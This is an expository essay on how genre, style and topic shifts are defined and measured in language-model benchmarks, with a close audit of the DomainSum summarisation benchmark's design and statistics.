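# Measuring distribution shift in language-model benchmarks by genre, style and topic

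## What genre, style and topic mean, and what counts as a shift

Distribution shift is a difference between a language model's training texts and the texts on which people later test or use it. Models tend to perform worse as that difference grows. Benchmarks, which are fixed test sets with an agreed scoring rule, can measure how much worse. A benchmark score alone does not show which difference caused the drop, because two collections of text rarely differ in only one respect.

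CNN and Fox News reports on the same trial differ in style when they cover the same events for much the same purpose but vary in length, tone and word choice. Two CNN stories, one about a football match and one about a murder, differ in topic, because the subject changes while the outlet and its habits stay the same. Any of these stories differs in genre from a Reddit post in which somebody recounts a bad weekend, because the purpose, the expected readers and the way the text opens and closes all change.

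In *DomainSum*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) built a benchmark for automatic summarisation around differences in genre, style and topic. They expected two news articles to be more similar than a news article and a Reddit post. Testing this requires a definition of shift, which comes from statistics, and definitions of the other three terms, on which scholars disagree.

### Changes in the input and changes in the right answer

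Call a model's input x and the correct output y. In summarisation, x is a document and y is the summary that a person wrote for it. The training distribution gives the probability of each document–summary pair in the data that trained the model, and the test distribution gives the same for the data that test it. A shift exists whenever the two distributions are unequal. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of 449 papers, split each distribution into two factors:

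p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

Here p(x) is how common input x is, and p(y|x) is how likely output y is to be correct for that input. Either can change while the other stays the same.

Covariate shift is a change in p(x) alone. For example, if a summariser is trained on CNN crime stories and tested on CNN football stories, its inputs contain scorelines and players' names that were rare in training. The task stays the same as long as CNN's editors summarise match reports in much the same way as court reports.

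When p(y|x) changes, the same input should get a different output. This is often called concept shift, but Hupkes and colleagues call it label shift. Their example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. The shift also occurs in news summaries. Among the five publishers that Yuan and Zhang compared, the New York Daily News keeps its summaries closest to the wording of the article, while The Washington Post condenses the most and adds the most new wording. Given the same article, a Daily News editor would probably copy a sentence where a Post editor would write a new one. A model trained on Daily News articles and their summaries would also copy sentences, so it would score badly on the Post's even if it understood every article.

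Both factors can also change together, which Hupkes and colleagues call full shift. Moving from one real source of text to another often changes both. Hupkes and colleagues acknowledge that a change of source can accidentally alter the labels, but they still classify such cases as covariate shift as long as the task stays the same. This convention seems lenient for summarisation, where the task is largely to imitate how a particular group of people shorten texts.

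How to interpret a drop in score depends on which distribution has changed. If only p(x) has changed, a drop suggests that the model handles unfamiliar text badly. If p(y|x) has changed, the drop may show only that two sets of editors disagree, and Hupkes and colleagues point out that it is then unclear which answer should count as good generalisation. One remedy is to train the model further on the new data. Another is to name the source in the input, as in "an article, to be summarised for the Post". The input then specifies which answer is wanted, so the change in p(y|x) becomes a change in p(x).

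### Why "domain" is ambiguous

Most of the literature talks about shifts between domains. Yuan and Zhang, following earlier work by Joshi and colleagues, define a domain as a metadata attribute that divides data into parts with different distributions. Metadata are facts recorded alongside a text, such as the newspaper that printed it or the subject heading it ran under. These facts identify a text's domain, but measurement is needed to tell whether the texts in different domains differ in distribution, and in what respects.

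Two collections of text can share a label such as "Twitter" and still differ widely in how hard they are for a model. In *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, Plank (2016) trained part-of-speech taggers, which mark each word as a noun, a verb and so on, on *Wall Street Journal* articles and then ran them on other kinds of text. The best tagger got just under 98% of words right on unseen *Journal* articles, 92.2% on emails, 92.3% on one collection of Twitter posts and 67.2% on another. About half the words in the harder Twitter collection never occurred in the training articles, against 28% in the easier one.

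Researchers also use "domain" to mean different things. Plank found that some attribute domain differences mainly to vocabulary, while others define a domain as the combination of a document's style, genre and medium. Ramponi and Plank (2020), in *Neural Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in NLP*, list topic, style, genre and register as possible meanings and prefer the term "variety". The thesis *Low-Resource Adaptation of Neural NLP Models* (2020) uses "domain" only for differences of topic and "genre" for the rest. Van der Wees, Bisazza and colleagues (2015), in *What's in a Domain?*, decided to avoid the word altogether.

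Plank's own proposal is to treat every dataset as a sample from a "variety space", written D ~ P(X, Y | V), where V stands for all the hidden factors that shape a text. These include its language or dialect, its topic and genre, the age and gender of its author, and others that nobody has identified yet. A domain is then a region of this space with no sharp boundary, and some texts are more typical of it than others. This account seems right, but it is hard to apply to a benchmark because, as Plank concedes, nobody knows how many factors there are or of what kind. Anyone who builds a benchmark has to pick a few factors, such as genre, style and topic, and let the others vary.

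### Genre, register, style and topic

Topic, the least disputed of the terms, is what a text is about. Van der Wees and colleagues note that it can be broad (sports) or narrow (football).

In *Register, Genre, and Style*, the linguists Biber and Conrad treat register, genre and style as three perspectives on the same texts. The register perspective looks at features that occur throughout a kind of text and explains them by the situation of use. Conversation is full of "I", "you" and questions because the speakers are interacting directly, while news reports have few of them because the reporter is addressing nobody in particular. The genre perspective looks at the conventional structure of a complete text, and its features may occur only once, like the greeting at the top of a letter. Style features also occur throughout a text, but in their account these reflect the aesthetic preferences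 of an author or a period and serve no communicative function. In a written chat between friends, for example, the frequent "I" and "you" are register features, the sign-off is a genre feature, and one friend's habit of never using capital letters is a style feature.

Other scholars distinguish these terms less strictly. Lee (2001), in *Genres, Registers, Text Types, Domains, and Styles*, observes that many writers use "genre" and "register" interchangeably, and notes that one linguist lists recipes as an example of both. Biber's earlier work had assigned genre by external criteria such as audience and purpose, and kept "text type" for groupings based on linguistic features. Lee finds that distinction attractive and uses "genre" in the external sense, but thinks linguists cannot yet define text types by their linguistic features, and so accepts looser uses of that term. Assigning genre by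 external criteria is useful in benchmarking because if texts were sorted into genres by their wording, a finding that genres differ in wording would only reflect how they were sorted.

In language technology, the categories tend to be coarser. Van der Wees and colleagues define genre as every property of a text except its topic, including style, so a news article and the reader comments below it can share a topic but differ in genre. By that definition, CNN and Fox presumably differ in genre too, though on a finer scale. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) also define genre by communicative purpose and style, and treat topic as independent of it, since a textbook and a novel can both be about sport.

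Barrett and colleagues also checked whether people can recognise these properties in a text. Twelve annotators read about 9,100 English sentences from eleven kinds of source, including fiction, interviews, textbooks and conversation. Three annotators labelled each sentence, and each passage of five sentences, for genre and topic. The majority choice of genre matched the recorded source for 68% of the single sentences and 81% of the passages. In a typical error, all three annotators took "Is that all that's left?", a line from a work of fiction, for conversation. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between annotators rose from 0.53 for single sentences to 0.66 for passages when they labelled genre. It stayed at 0.52 for ten broad topics and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 for a hundred narrow ones. The fall apparently occurred because readers of single sentences often agreed that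 there was no topic to name, while readers of passages saw a topic but disagreed about what it was. These results suggest that people can recognise genre fairly well given enough context, but that fine-grained topic labels depend a good deal on who assigns them.

Definitions differ most for style. Yuan and Zhang define it as differences in tone, length, word frequency and polarisation between sources or authors within one genre, but in the benchmark itself, each publisher counts as a style. This makes the label easy to apply, but publishers differ in more than how they write. They choose different stories, so part of a gap between CNN and Fox may come from topic. They also write summaries differently, so part of the gap may come from a change in p(y|x).

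Yuan and Zhang say that their three levels were inspired by DiMarco and Hirst (1993), *A Computational Theory of Goal-Directed Style in Syntax*, but the connection is looser than the citation suggests. DiMarco and Hirst's three levels are primitive elements (the stylistic effects of parts of a sentence), abstract elements (patterns built out of those) and stylistic goals such as clarity or concreteness. These are all levels of style, and the scheme doesn't place genre above style or style above topic. DiMarco and Hirst also see style as purposeful, where Biber and Conrad see aesthetic preference, and they tie the shared style of a group of writers to a genre such as the medical textbook. They show well that style can vary while content stays nearly fixed, by comparing translations of a Bible verse about a house in a storm. One ends "and what a fall it had!" and another "It collapsed under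 all this and was completely ruined."

Research on authorship defines style more narrowly. In *Authorship Identification Under Domain Shift*, Wang (2026) defines authorial style as the set of choices that a writer makes repeatedly across texts. Wang warns that researchers who build systems to rewrite text "in another style" usually mean something else, such as formality, politeness or sentiment. Even the authorial sense is contested. Wang recounts the linguist Jack Grieve's argument that programs for identifying authors actually detect small differences of register. Grieve's evidence is that counts of ordinary grammatical words distinguish two columnists at the same newspaper because one tends to narrate and the other to expound.

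Using one definition for each term won't settle the disagreements over them, but it is enough to compare experiments. A genre is a conventional kind of text with its own purpose and form, such as a news report, a chat or a scientific paper. Register, the way language varies with the situation of use, overlaps with genre, and some relevant studies measure it instead. Style is an author's or outlet's habits of wording and form within a genre. Genre, style and topic can then serve as levels, meaning properties in which two sets of texts may differ.

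Genres and topics have no standard set of evenly spaced levels. Biber and Conrad point out that academic prose is a register, and so are research articles, medical research articles, and the methods sections of experimental medical research articles. Topics subdivide in the same way. A finding that genre shifts are more damaging than topic shifts therefore applies to the particular genres and topics compared, and might change with a wider choice of topics or a narrower choice of genres.

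### Scores and training set-ups

An abstractive summariser writes its own sentences, whereas an extractive one selects sentences from the document. Researchers score an abstractive summary automatically by comparing it with a reference summary written by a human. The usual unit of comparison is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words. "The storm destroyed the house" contains five unigrams (single words), four bigrams (pairs) and three trigrams.

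ROUGE scores measure how much wording two texts share. ROUGE-1 counts shared unigrams, ROUGE-2 counts shared bigrams, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference is the sentence about the storm and the model's summary is "The storm wrecked the house", four of five unigrams and two of four bigrams match, and the longest common series has four words, so the scores are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.8. Yuan and Zhang report the geometric mean of the three, which here is the cube root of 0.32, or about 0.68 (68 on the usual scale of 0 to 100). "A gale flattened the home" means nearly the same thing but shares no bigram with the reference, so its ROUGE-2 and geometric mean are both zero. ROUGE therefore gives higher scores to a model that copies from the document whenever the human reference copied too.

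BERTScore penalizes paraphrase less than ROUGE does. It uses a language model to turn each word into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning in context. It then pairs each word in one text with the most similar word in the other and averages the similarities. The scores cluster near the top of the scale. When Yuan and Zhang tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on five genres, ROUGE ranged from 10.9 to 25.0 and BERTScore only from 81.5 to 89.3, so a one-point gap means more in BERTScore than in ROUGE.

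Some studies have a model make a yes-or-no judgement instead of writing a text, such as whether the same person wrote two documents. These studies often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also written AUC. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "yes" case than to a randomly chosen "no" case. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1.

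Nearly all current models are first pretrained on a very large body of general text. Researchers can then prepare a model for one of these tests by fine-tuning or prompting. In fine-tuning, they train the model further on examples of the task, such as several thousand news articles with their summaries, which changes its internal parameters. Prompting does not change these parameters. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction and the document, while a few-shot prompt also includes some worked examples. Yuan and Zhang used two examples, drawn at random from the training data of the relevant domain.

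What "shift" can mean depends on whether a model is fine-tuned or tested zero-shot. With fine-tuning, the experimenter knows the training distribution and can change it on purpose, say by training on CNN and testing on Fox. A zero-shot test has no training set apart from the pretraining text, which is not public for many large models. Hupkes and colleagues classify a study as "assumed shift" when the researchers assume, without checking, that the training and test data differ. A low zero-shot score on Reddit posts could mean that such posts were rare in pretraining, that they are hard to summarise, or that the people who summarised them wrote in a way the model does not.

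## How a benchmark can be built to separate the levels

The builder of a benchmark can separate genre, style and topic by choosing which texts to compare. A nested design fixes the coarser property and varies the finer one within it, for example by comparing five publishers within news and then five topics within one publisher. A crossed design includes texts of every genre on every topic. Yuan and Zhang chose a nested design for DomainSum, but the sizes of their datasets suggest that the levels do not fit inside one another as described.

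### DomainSum's fifteen datasets

For the genre level, Yuan and Zhang took five existing collections, one per genre. The news set is CNN/DailyMail, which Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues assembled from the websites of CNN and the British *Daily Mail* in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015). Both sites print a few bullet points with each article, and researchers join these to make the reference summary. The academic set uses the introductions of papers as documents and their abstracts as summaries. The social posts come from a Reddit forum where people confess to blunders, and each post's summary is its author's own "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") line. The dialogues are text-message chats that linguists wrote for the SAMSum dataset. The how-to guides come from WikiHow, with the main steps as the summary.

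Yuan and Zhang write that DomainSum's academic papers come from arXiv, mainly a physics, mathematics and computer science archive, but their tables label the set PubMed, the name of a biomedical database. PubMed is almost certainly right. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Extractive Summarization as Text Matching*, had already prepared a PubMed set of 83,233 training pairs, 4,946 validation pairs (for tuning a model) and 5,025 test pairs. Its documents average 444 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and its summaries 209.5. DomainSum's academic set matches on all five figures. The source matters because biomedical papers differ from news in topic as well as genre. Also, an abstract covers the whole paper, so it can include results that do not appear in the introduction, which is the model's only input.

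For the style level, Yuan and Zhang used only news articles and compared five publishers: CNN, Fox News, the New York *Daily News*, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. The articles come from the *Newsroom* corpus (Grusky, Naaman and Artzi, 2018), which holds 1.3 million articles that 38 publishers put online between 1998 and 2017. Its summaries are the short descriptions that publishers put in a web page's metadata for search engines and social media to display.

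The five publications in DomainSum, which Yuan and Zhang call the "top five publications", are not quite the top five by size. Their sets are exactly the same sizes as five of the ten that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) prepared for *Exploring Domain Shift in Extractive Text Summarization*. Of those ten, CNN ranks eighth by number of training articles, and *The Guardian*, which ranks fourth, is missing from DomainSum. CNN was presumably included because the topic level was supposed to compare topics within CNN.

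Wang and colleagues also offered evidence that a publisher can count as a domain. They trained a simple classifier to tell five outlets apart, and it was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the classifier may not have relied on style. One of the outlets, Mashable, writes a lot about technology, so subject words alone would have helped identify its articles.

For the topic level, Yuan and Zhang report that they sorted the CNN articles with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical model from 2003. LDA treats a topic as a set of word probabilities and a document as a mixture of topics. "Midfielder" would be a likely word under one topic and "prosecutor" under another, and a report on a footballer's trial would mix the two. With no topics supplied in advance, the algorithm estimates the topics and mixtures together, choosing those that make the words in the articles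 as probable as possible. Words that often occur in the same articles end up in the same topic. People then read each topic's most likely words and give it a name.

Yuan and Zhang kept the five most frequent topics, which they named Soccer, Crime, Family, Media and Law, and manually removed articles that had little to do with their assigned topic. This makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also makes the topics look more distinct than they are on a real news site, because articles that mix topics are the most likely to be removed. Crime and Law must still overlap a good deal.

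The published paper states that this structure "is not a fully branched tree". Only news divides into publishers, and only CNN divides into topics. A full tree with five branches at every point would need 5 genres, 25 publishers and 125 topic sets. DomainSum has five sets at each level, fifteen in all. The rest would be difficult to fill in even with unlimited labour, because it is unclear what would correspond to a publisher in a collection of chats that linguists wrote.

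### What one open branch can and cannot estimate

The cost of leaving branches closed is easiest to see with a single measurable feature. Let F be the length of a summary, G its genre, S its style (here the publisher) and T its topic. E[F | G] means the average of F within a genre, and Var means variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For nested labels, the law of total variance divides the variance of F into four parts:

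Var(F) = Var(E[F | G]) + E[Var(E[F | G, S] | G)] + E[Var(E[F | G, S, T] | G, S)] + E[Var(F | G, S, T)]

- **Genre:** Var(E[F | G]) is the variance among the genres' own averages.
- **Style:** E[Var(E[F | G, S] | G)] comes from measuring, inside each genre, how much the publishers' averages vary, and then averaging that figure over all genres.
- **Topic:** E[Var(E[F | G, S, T] | G, S)] comes from measuring how much the topics' averages vary inside each publisher, and then averaging over all publishers in all genres.
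- **Remainder:** E[Var(F | G, S, T)] is the variance left among texts that share a genre, a publisher and a topic.

The style term is an average over five genres, but DomainSum has data on publishers for only one of them, news. The news publishers' average summaries range from 22.9 tokens at the *Post* to 36.0 at the *Times*, with a variance of about 22 if each publisher counts equally. DomainSum doesn't rule out a much larger variance in another genre. If five medical journals had abstracts averaging 150, 200, 250, 250 and 300 words because of their different rules for contributors, their variance would be 2,600. The style term would then be about 538 instead of 22, even if the other three genres were just like news. The topic term is even harder to estimate because it needs a figure for each of 25 publishers, and DomainSum provides that figure for only one.

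All five genres are present, but each is represented by only one source, so an observed gap between two genres is also a gap between two sources. If each genre's source were picked at random, the expected variance among the five observed averages would equal the genre term plus four-fifths of the style term. Separating the two terms requires a second and third source for each genre, not more documents from the same five sources.

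A genre contrast in DomainSum therefore includes changes of style and topic, but it is not necessarily larger than a contrast of style alone. If news and how-to guides each have one outlet whose summaries average 20 words and another whose summaries average 80, both genres average 50, so the genre term is zero and the style term is 900. Effects can also partly cancel in a single comparison. If a new genre makes summaries 20 words longer and the particular outlet makes them 15 words shorter, the observed difference is 5 words, which is less than the outlet's effect alone.

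A weaker guarantee is that, if texts are drawn at random from whole genres and every genre counts equally, the average squared difference between two texts of different genres is at least as large as the average between two texts of the same genre. This guarantee does not cover any particular pair of genres, such as news and Reddit, and it applies to individual texts, whereas DomainSum compares datasets' averages and models' scores. The data could therefore have contradicted the expected order, in which genre shifts are largest and topic shifts smallest.

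### Auditing the nesting

Everything so far assumes that the levels are nested. Yuan and Zhang write that the style sets derive "exclusively" from the first genre set, CNN/DailyMail, and the topic sets from the first style set, CNN. Both statements are hard to believe given their own tables.

The style sets cannot come from CNN/DailyMail, because four of the five publishers are not in it. The five sets together contain 426,217 training pairs, while CNN/DailyMail has only 287,084. Wang and colleagues, who worked with the same Newsroom articles, used CNN/DailyMail as a separate dataset for a harder test with a larger gap. A shared genre label and one shared website connect the genre level to the style level.

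The topic sets raise a more serious problem:

| Dataset | Training pairs | Validation pairs | Test pairs | Mean document length (tokens) | Mean summary length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail (genre level) | 287,084 | 13,367 | 11,489 | 772 | 58 |
| CNN (style level) | 43,466 | 4,563 | 4,619 | 971 | 31 |
| Soccer | 16,313 | 1,889 | 1,546 | 643 | 53 |
| Crime | 24,597 | 1,131 | 973 | 731 | 66 |
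| Family | 26,019 | 1,176 | 1,047 | 870 | 67 |
| Media | 24,364 | 1,189 | 919 | 797 | 57 |
| Law | 15,564 | 550 | 532 | 796 | 71 |
| All five topics | 106,857 | 5,935 | 5,017 | | |

The five most common topics together have more than twice as many training pairs as the CNN set that supposedly contains them. Their summaries average 53 to 71 tokens, depending on the topic, which is about twice the average of 31 for all CNN summaries but close to the CNN/DailyMail average of 58. Yuan and Zhang most likely drew the topic sets from CNN/DailyMail, where the summaries are bullet points, and not from Newsroom, where they are short web descriptions.

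Perhaps they used only the CNN half of CNN/DailyMail, which would at least keep the publisher fixed. The document counts are evidence against this too. Hermann and colleagues list 90,266 training, 1,220 validation and 1,093 test documents from CNN, each fewer than the corresponding total for the topics. LDA allows an article to belong to several topics, so double counting could inflate the topic totals. But the Soccer test set alone, with 1,546 pairs, is larger than CNN's entire test set.

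The topic sets probably keep the original division of CNN/DailyMail into training, validation and test data. If Yuan and Zhang had pooled the articles and divided them again, each topic should have roughly the same proportions of training and validation data. But the Soccer validation set is 11.6% as large as its training set, and the Law validation set only 3.5%. Hermann and colleagues divided their data by date, with validation articles from March 2015 and test articles from April 2015. Both months fall in the European football season, which may be why Soccer is so prominent in them. If the topic sets do keep this division, and if no article counts twice, then at least 3,924 of the 5,017 test pairs, or 78%, come from the *Daily Mail*. Matching the released topic sets against CNN/DailyMail article by article would show whether this is right.

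A comparison between the style level and the topic level is also a comparison between two kinds of summary, web descriptions and bullet points. The two datasets would pair the same CNN article with different summaries, which is a change in p(y|x), the probability of an output for a given input. Yuan and Zhang say they took CNN from Newsroom to keep summaries consistent across levels, but the summary lengths suggest that this choice made them inconsistent. Differences between topics may also partly reflect differences between publishers, since soccer stories could come mostly from the *Daily Mail* and legal stories more often from CNN.

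Comparisons within a level are more reliable, because the five publishers all come from Newsroom and the five topics all seem to come from CNN/DailyMail. It seems best to read DomainSum as three separate sets of comparisons that share a label rather than as one hierarchy.

### Crossing genre with topic

Even a complete tree would leave a gap. If the topics inside CNN are soccer and crime, while those inside PubMed are cancer and diabetes, then no topic occurs in both genres, and nobody can compare the genres with the topic held constant. A crossed design makes this possible by including every combination. The average of some feature or score for genre g and topic t can then be written as

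m(g, t) = μ + a(g) + b(t) + c(g, t)

where μ is the overall average, a(g) is the effect of the genre across all topics, and b(t) is the effect of the topic across all genres. The last part, c(g, t), is the interaction, meaning whatever is peculiar to that combination. Comments on politics might be angrier than either comments in general or politics in general would lead one to expect, for example. When topics vary only inside news, b(t) and c(news, t) always appear added together, so an effect of topic that is special to news looks exactly like a general one.

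Van der Wees and colleagues built a crossed dataset called Gen&Topic to study machine translation from Arabic to English. They collected news articles from the web along with readers' comments on them, and had both translated by hand. The articles and comments represent two genres, newswire and user-generated text. Each article and its comments share a topic, taken from the website's label for the article: culture, economy, health, politics or security.

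For each article, the dataset includes similar amounts of text from the two genres. Politics has 15,800 Arabic tokens of each, and health, the smallest topic, has 9,700 from articles and 9,300 from comments. The whole set has 73,200 tokens of news and 71,300 of comments. Without this balance, the comments might be mostly about politics and the articles mostly about culture, and the difference between their averages would again mix the effects of genre and topic.

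A balanced test set is not enough if the model was trained on far more news than comments. Van der Wees and colleagues therefore also trimmed their training data to about 200,000 sentence pairs, with 6 million Arabic tokens from each genre and topics spread as evenly as possible. All of it came from the same websites as the test texts. DomainSum does not do this for the models it tests by prompting, because the experimenters cannot control their pretraining data.

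The main weakness of this design is the assumption that comments are about the same topic as the article. In one of the dataset's own examples, the article reports that Yemen is considering 13 new industrial zones, and the comment calls for independence from "the northern occupation". Both are labelled "economy", but the comment is plainly about politics. Pairing comments with articles therefore keeps the occasion for writing fixed but controls for topic only approximately. Van der Wees and colleagues also selected well-formed comments, and they note that text messages and chats are much harder to translate. The genre gap measured on Gen&Topic therefore probably understates the gap between news and messier kinds of user-generated text.

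The genre effect is also broad, because news writers and commenters differ in purpose, training, dialect and spelling. This fits van der Wees and colleagues' definition of genre, which covers everything except topic. But the design cannot separate genre from style in the sense that DomainSum requires. Separating them would take a third dimension, with several outlets in each genre and all topics in each outlet.

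### Rewriting the same content

Topic drift disappears if the same content occurs in several forms. Translations of one book would work, but few texts exist in enough versions, so researchers now often have a language model write the versions. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) takes this approach. It tests whether a linear probe trained on formal medical prose still works when the wording, the medical specialty or the source of the questions changes. The probe is a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and predicts whether a statement is true.

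Mishra and colleagues took 500 questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing exam, and paired each once with its correct answer and once with a wrong one. They used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write each pair in four registers: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, the shorthand of clinical notes, and online slang with "tbh" and "lol". This gave 4,000 texts. In the main experiment, they trained the probe on textbook versions of 400 questions and tested it on the other 100 in all four registers. The test questions were therefore the same in every register, and the probe had not been trained on any of them in any form. The yes-or-no instruction around each question was also the same.

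In principle, rephrasing a question isolates register very well, because the correct answer stays the same and only p(x), the probability of the input, should change. In DomainSum, more than p(x) may change between publishers, because they summarise differently.

The method depends on the rewriter preserving the meaning of each claim. A language model asked to restate a false medical claim may soften or correct it, which would leave the text with the wrong label. Mishra and colleagues had other models grade how faithful the rewrites were, and repeated the analysis without the wrong answers that scored badly. The four registers may also reflect only one model's idea of how patients and doctors write, so they generated the whole set again with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They also tried the probe on 84 questions that members of the public had posted on a forum. These questions are more realistic,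 but they also differ from the exam questions in content, which rewriting was meant to control.

A further limitation, which is harder to fix, is that register and content go together in real life. An exam question describes a whole case, often with test results, and hardly any patient would write that in slang. Rewriting therefore measures the effect of register without the changes in content that normally accompany it. This is the right measurement for finding a cause, but perhaps not for predicting how well a system will perform with actual patients.

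Mishra and colleagues studied specialty and source with existing texts instead of rewrites. For specialty, they used labels that other researchers had given to 351 of the 500 MedQA questions. They trained on seven of the fifteen specialties and tested on the other eight, always in textbook prose, and repeated this with five random divisions. This doesn't fully separate the specialties, because their content overlaps. Neurology and rheumatology patients both report fatigue and weakness, for instance, so a test specialty may closely resemble one used in training.

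To test the effect of source, they applied the MedQA probe to questions from Indian medical entrance exams and from a third exam collection. Changing the source also changes the country, the mix of specialties and the way examiners invent wrong answers, among other things. To isolate the effect of question format, they had 100 of the Indian questions rewritten as MedQA-style case descriptions, with the answers unchanged. An experimenter could apply the same method to DomainSum by pairing the same CNN articles with both a web description and a set of bullet points, then measuring how much the kind of summary matters by itself.

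### Sorting existing texts with a topic model

Rewriting and pairing both require new material. An easier option is to use a topic model to find texts on the same subject in each genre of a large, genre-labelled collection. Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024) used this method in *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*. They gave a language model five examples of each of two genres and asked it to classify further texts, to test whether it would do worse when those texts were on a different topic from the examples.

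Roussinov and colleagues used a corpus of about 1.7 million texts in six genres, including news, reviews, instructions and personal stories. They scored every text on each of 25 topics, using a topic model trained on a separate and much larger collection of web pages. For a topic such as sports, the highest-scoring texts in each genre are "on-topic" and the lowest-scoring are "off-topic". The test texts are always on-topic, while the examples are on-topic in one condition and off-topic in the other. The test texts, the two genres and the number of examples stay fixed, and only the topic of the examples changes.

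They did this once for each of the 25 topics, each time with a randomly chosen pair of genres and ten test texts. They took a 1,000-character window from a random place in each text, because a standard opening, such as the question at the top of every Stack Exchange page, could reveal the genre.

The window removes only some clues. Each genre in the corpus comes from a single source, with all the instructions from Stack Exchange, the encyclopedia articles from Wikipedia and the reviews from Amazon. Roussinov and colleagues acknowledge that a model might recognise the source by superficial features such as formatting. These clues would work equally well on any topic, so they would tend to make a change of topic look less harmful than it is.

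The sources also favour certain subjects, with Amazon reviews leaning towards entertainment, religion and the arts, and news texts towards markets and international politics. A text enters the on-topic group by scoring high relative to others in its genre, so the most sport-like texts in a genre that seldom covers sport may not be about sport. The "off-topic" label is vaguer still, because it does not specify a subject. The difference between the two groups will vary by topic, and it is probably larger than most topic changes a system would meet in use, because both groups come from the extremes of the ranking.

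The topic model is also a problem, because it groups words that occur together, whether or not they share a subject. Roussinov and colleagues named one of their 25 topics "Life2", and its leading words include "time", "back", "good", "things", "bit" and "lot". These words seem to reflect informal writing more than any subject, and the personal stories lean towards this topic. Another topic consists mainly of dates and the word "posted". Sorting texts by topics like these changes the register or page layout along with the subject, or even instead of it. DomainSum's topic sets also come from a topic model, though names such as Soccer and Crime suggest clearer subjects, and the manual check should have removed the worst mismatches.

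## How length, compression, coverage, density, novelty and diversity are computed

Yuan and Zhang describe each of DomainSum's fifteen datasets with eight statistics: the average lengths of the documents and of the summaries, compression, density, coverage, novelty (which they call abstractiveness), and the diversity of the documents and of the summaries. All eight come from counting words, so they take little compute and anyone can repeat them. But small choices in the counting can change the results a lot, and several of DomainSum's published figures do not follow from its published formulas.

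All the calculations use the same example. The document is "the court fined the club after fans threw flares at the referee", which has 12 words. The summary is "club fined after fans threw flares", which has 6.

### Compression, coverage and density

Grusky and colleagues devised three measures to compare how the publishers in Newsroom summarise their articles. The simplest is compression:

Compression = |D| / |S|

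Here |D| is the number of words in the document and |S| is the number in the summary. In the example, compression is 12/6 = 2. Higher compression means the writer had to leave out more, and a model must be more precise in picking out what matters.

Coverage and density measure copying, and both are computed from fragments of the summary that also occur in the document. The procedure starts at the first word of the summary and finds the longest run of words from there that appears in the document. That run becomes a fragment, and the search resumes at the word after it. A word that doesn't appear in the document counts as new, and the search moves to the next word.

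In the example, "club" appears in the document but "club fined" does not, so "club" is a fragment of one word. "Fined" is another. The rest of the summary, "after fans threw flares", appears in the document exactly as it stands and forms a fragment of four words. (The pseudocode that Grusky and colleagues print would skip one-word matches if followed literally, apparently because of an off-by-one slip. Under their written description, one-word matches count.)

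If |f| is the number of words in a fragment and the sums run over all fragments, then

Coverage = (1/|S|) · Σ |f|

Density = (1/|S|) · Σ |f|²

Coverage is the share of the summary's words that come from the document, here (1 + 1 + 4)/6 = 1.0. Density is the average length of the fragment that a summary word belongs to, here (1 + 1 + 16)/6 = 3.0. The lengths are squared because a four-word fragment contributes its length once for each of its four words.

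Density is useful because a writer can take every word from the document and still build new sentences. If the summary's words were reversed to "flares threw fans after fined club", coverage would still be 1.0, but density would fall to 1.0 because no two neighbouring words would come from the same copied passage.

Neither measure accounts for meaning. Replacing "fined" with "punished" would lower coverage even though the summary would be just as faithful. The false summary "fans fined after club threw flares" has a coverage of 1.0.

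### Novelty, and a second kind of coverage

Novelty measures the opposite of copying by counting the n-grams in a summary that do not occur in the document. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, used it to describe XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. They wanted a dataset on which copying sentences would not work well. About 36% of the words and 83% of the bigrams in XSum's summaries were absent from the articles, compared with 17% of the words and 54% of the bigrams for both CNN and the *Daily Mail*.

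Narayan and colleagues reported each n-gram length from one to four separately, while Yuan and Zhang combine unigrams, bigrams and trigrams into one average:

Novelty = (1/3) · Σ (novel n-grams in S / all n-grams in S), for n = 1, 2, 3

All six words of the example summary occur in the document. Of its five bigrams, "club fined" and "fined after" are new. Of its four trigrams, "club fined after" and "fined after fans" are new. Novelty is therefore (0/6 + 2/5 + 2/4)/3 = 0.30.

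Coverage in DomainSum is also an average over the three lengths:

n-gram coverage = (1/3) · Σ (n-grams in S that occur in D / all n-grams in S), for n = 1, 2, 3

In the example, n-gram coverage is (6/6 + 3/5 + 2/4)/3 = 0.70, whereas fragment coverage is 1.0. Fragment coverage depends only on which words the writer used, because any word that occurs in the document is in some fragment. It always equals one minus unigram novelty. N-gram coverage also depends on word order, so it overlaps with density. Yuan and Zhang cite a 2015 paper on extractive summarisation by Yogatama, Liu and Smith for n-gram coverage, not the Newsroom paper, so a reader who knows only the Newsroom definition of coverage could easily misread their figures.

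### Coverage and novelty do not add up

Every n-gram in a summary either occurs in the document or does not, so coverage and novelty must sum to 1 under DomainSum's formulas, as 0.70 and 0.30 do in the example. However, Yuan and Zhang report a coverage of 55.24% and a novelty of 70.24% for CNN/DailyMail, which sum to 125.48%. The sum is over 100% for all fifteen datasets, from 110.45% for Fox to 126.80% for Soccer, so a typing error in one cell cannot be the cause.

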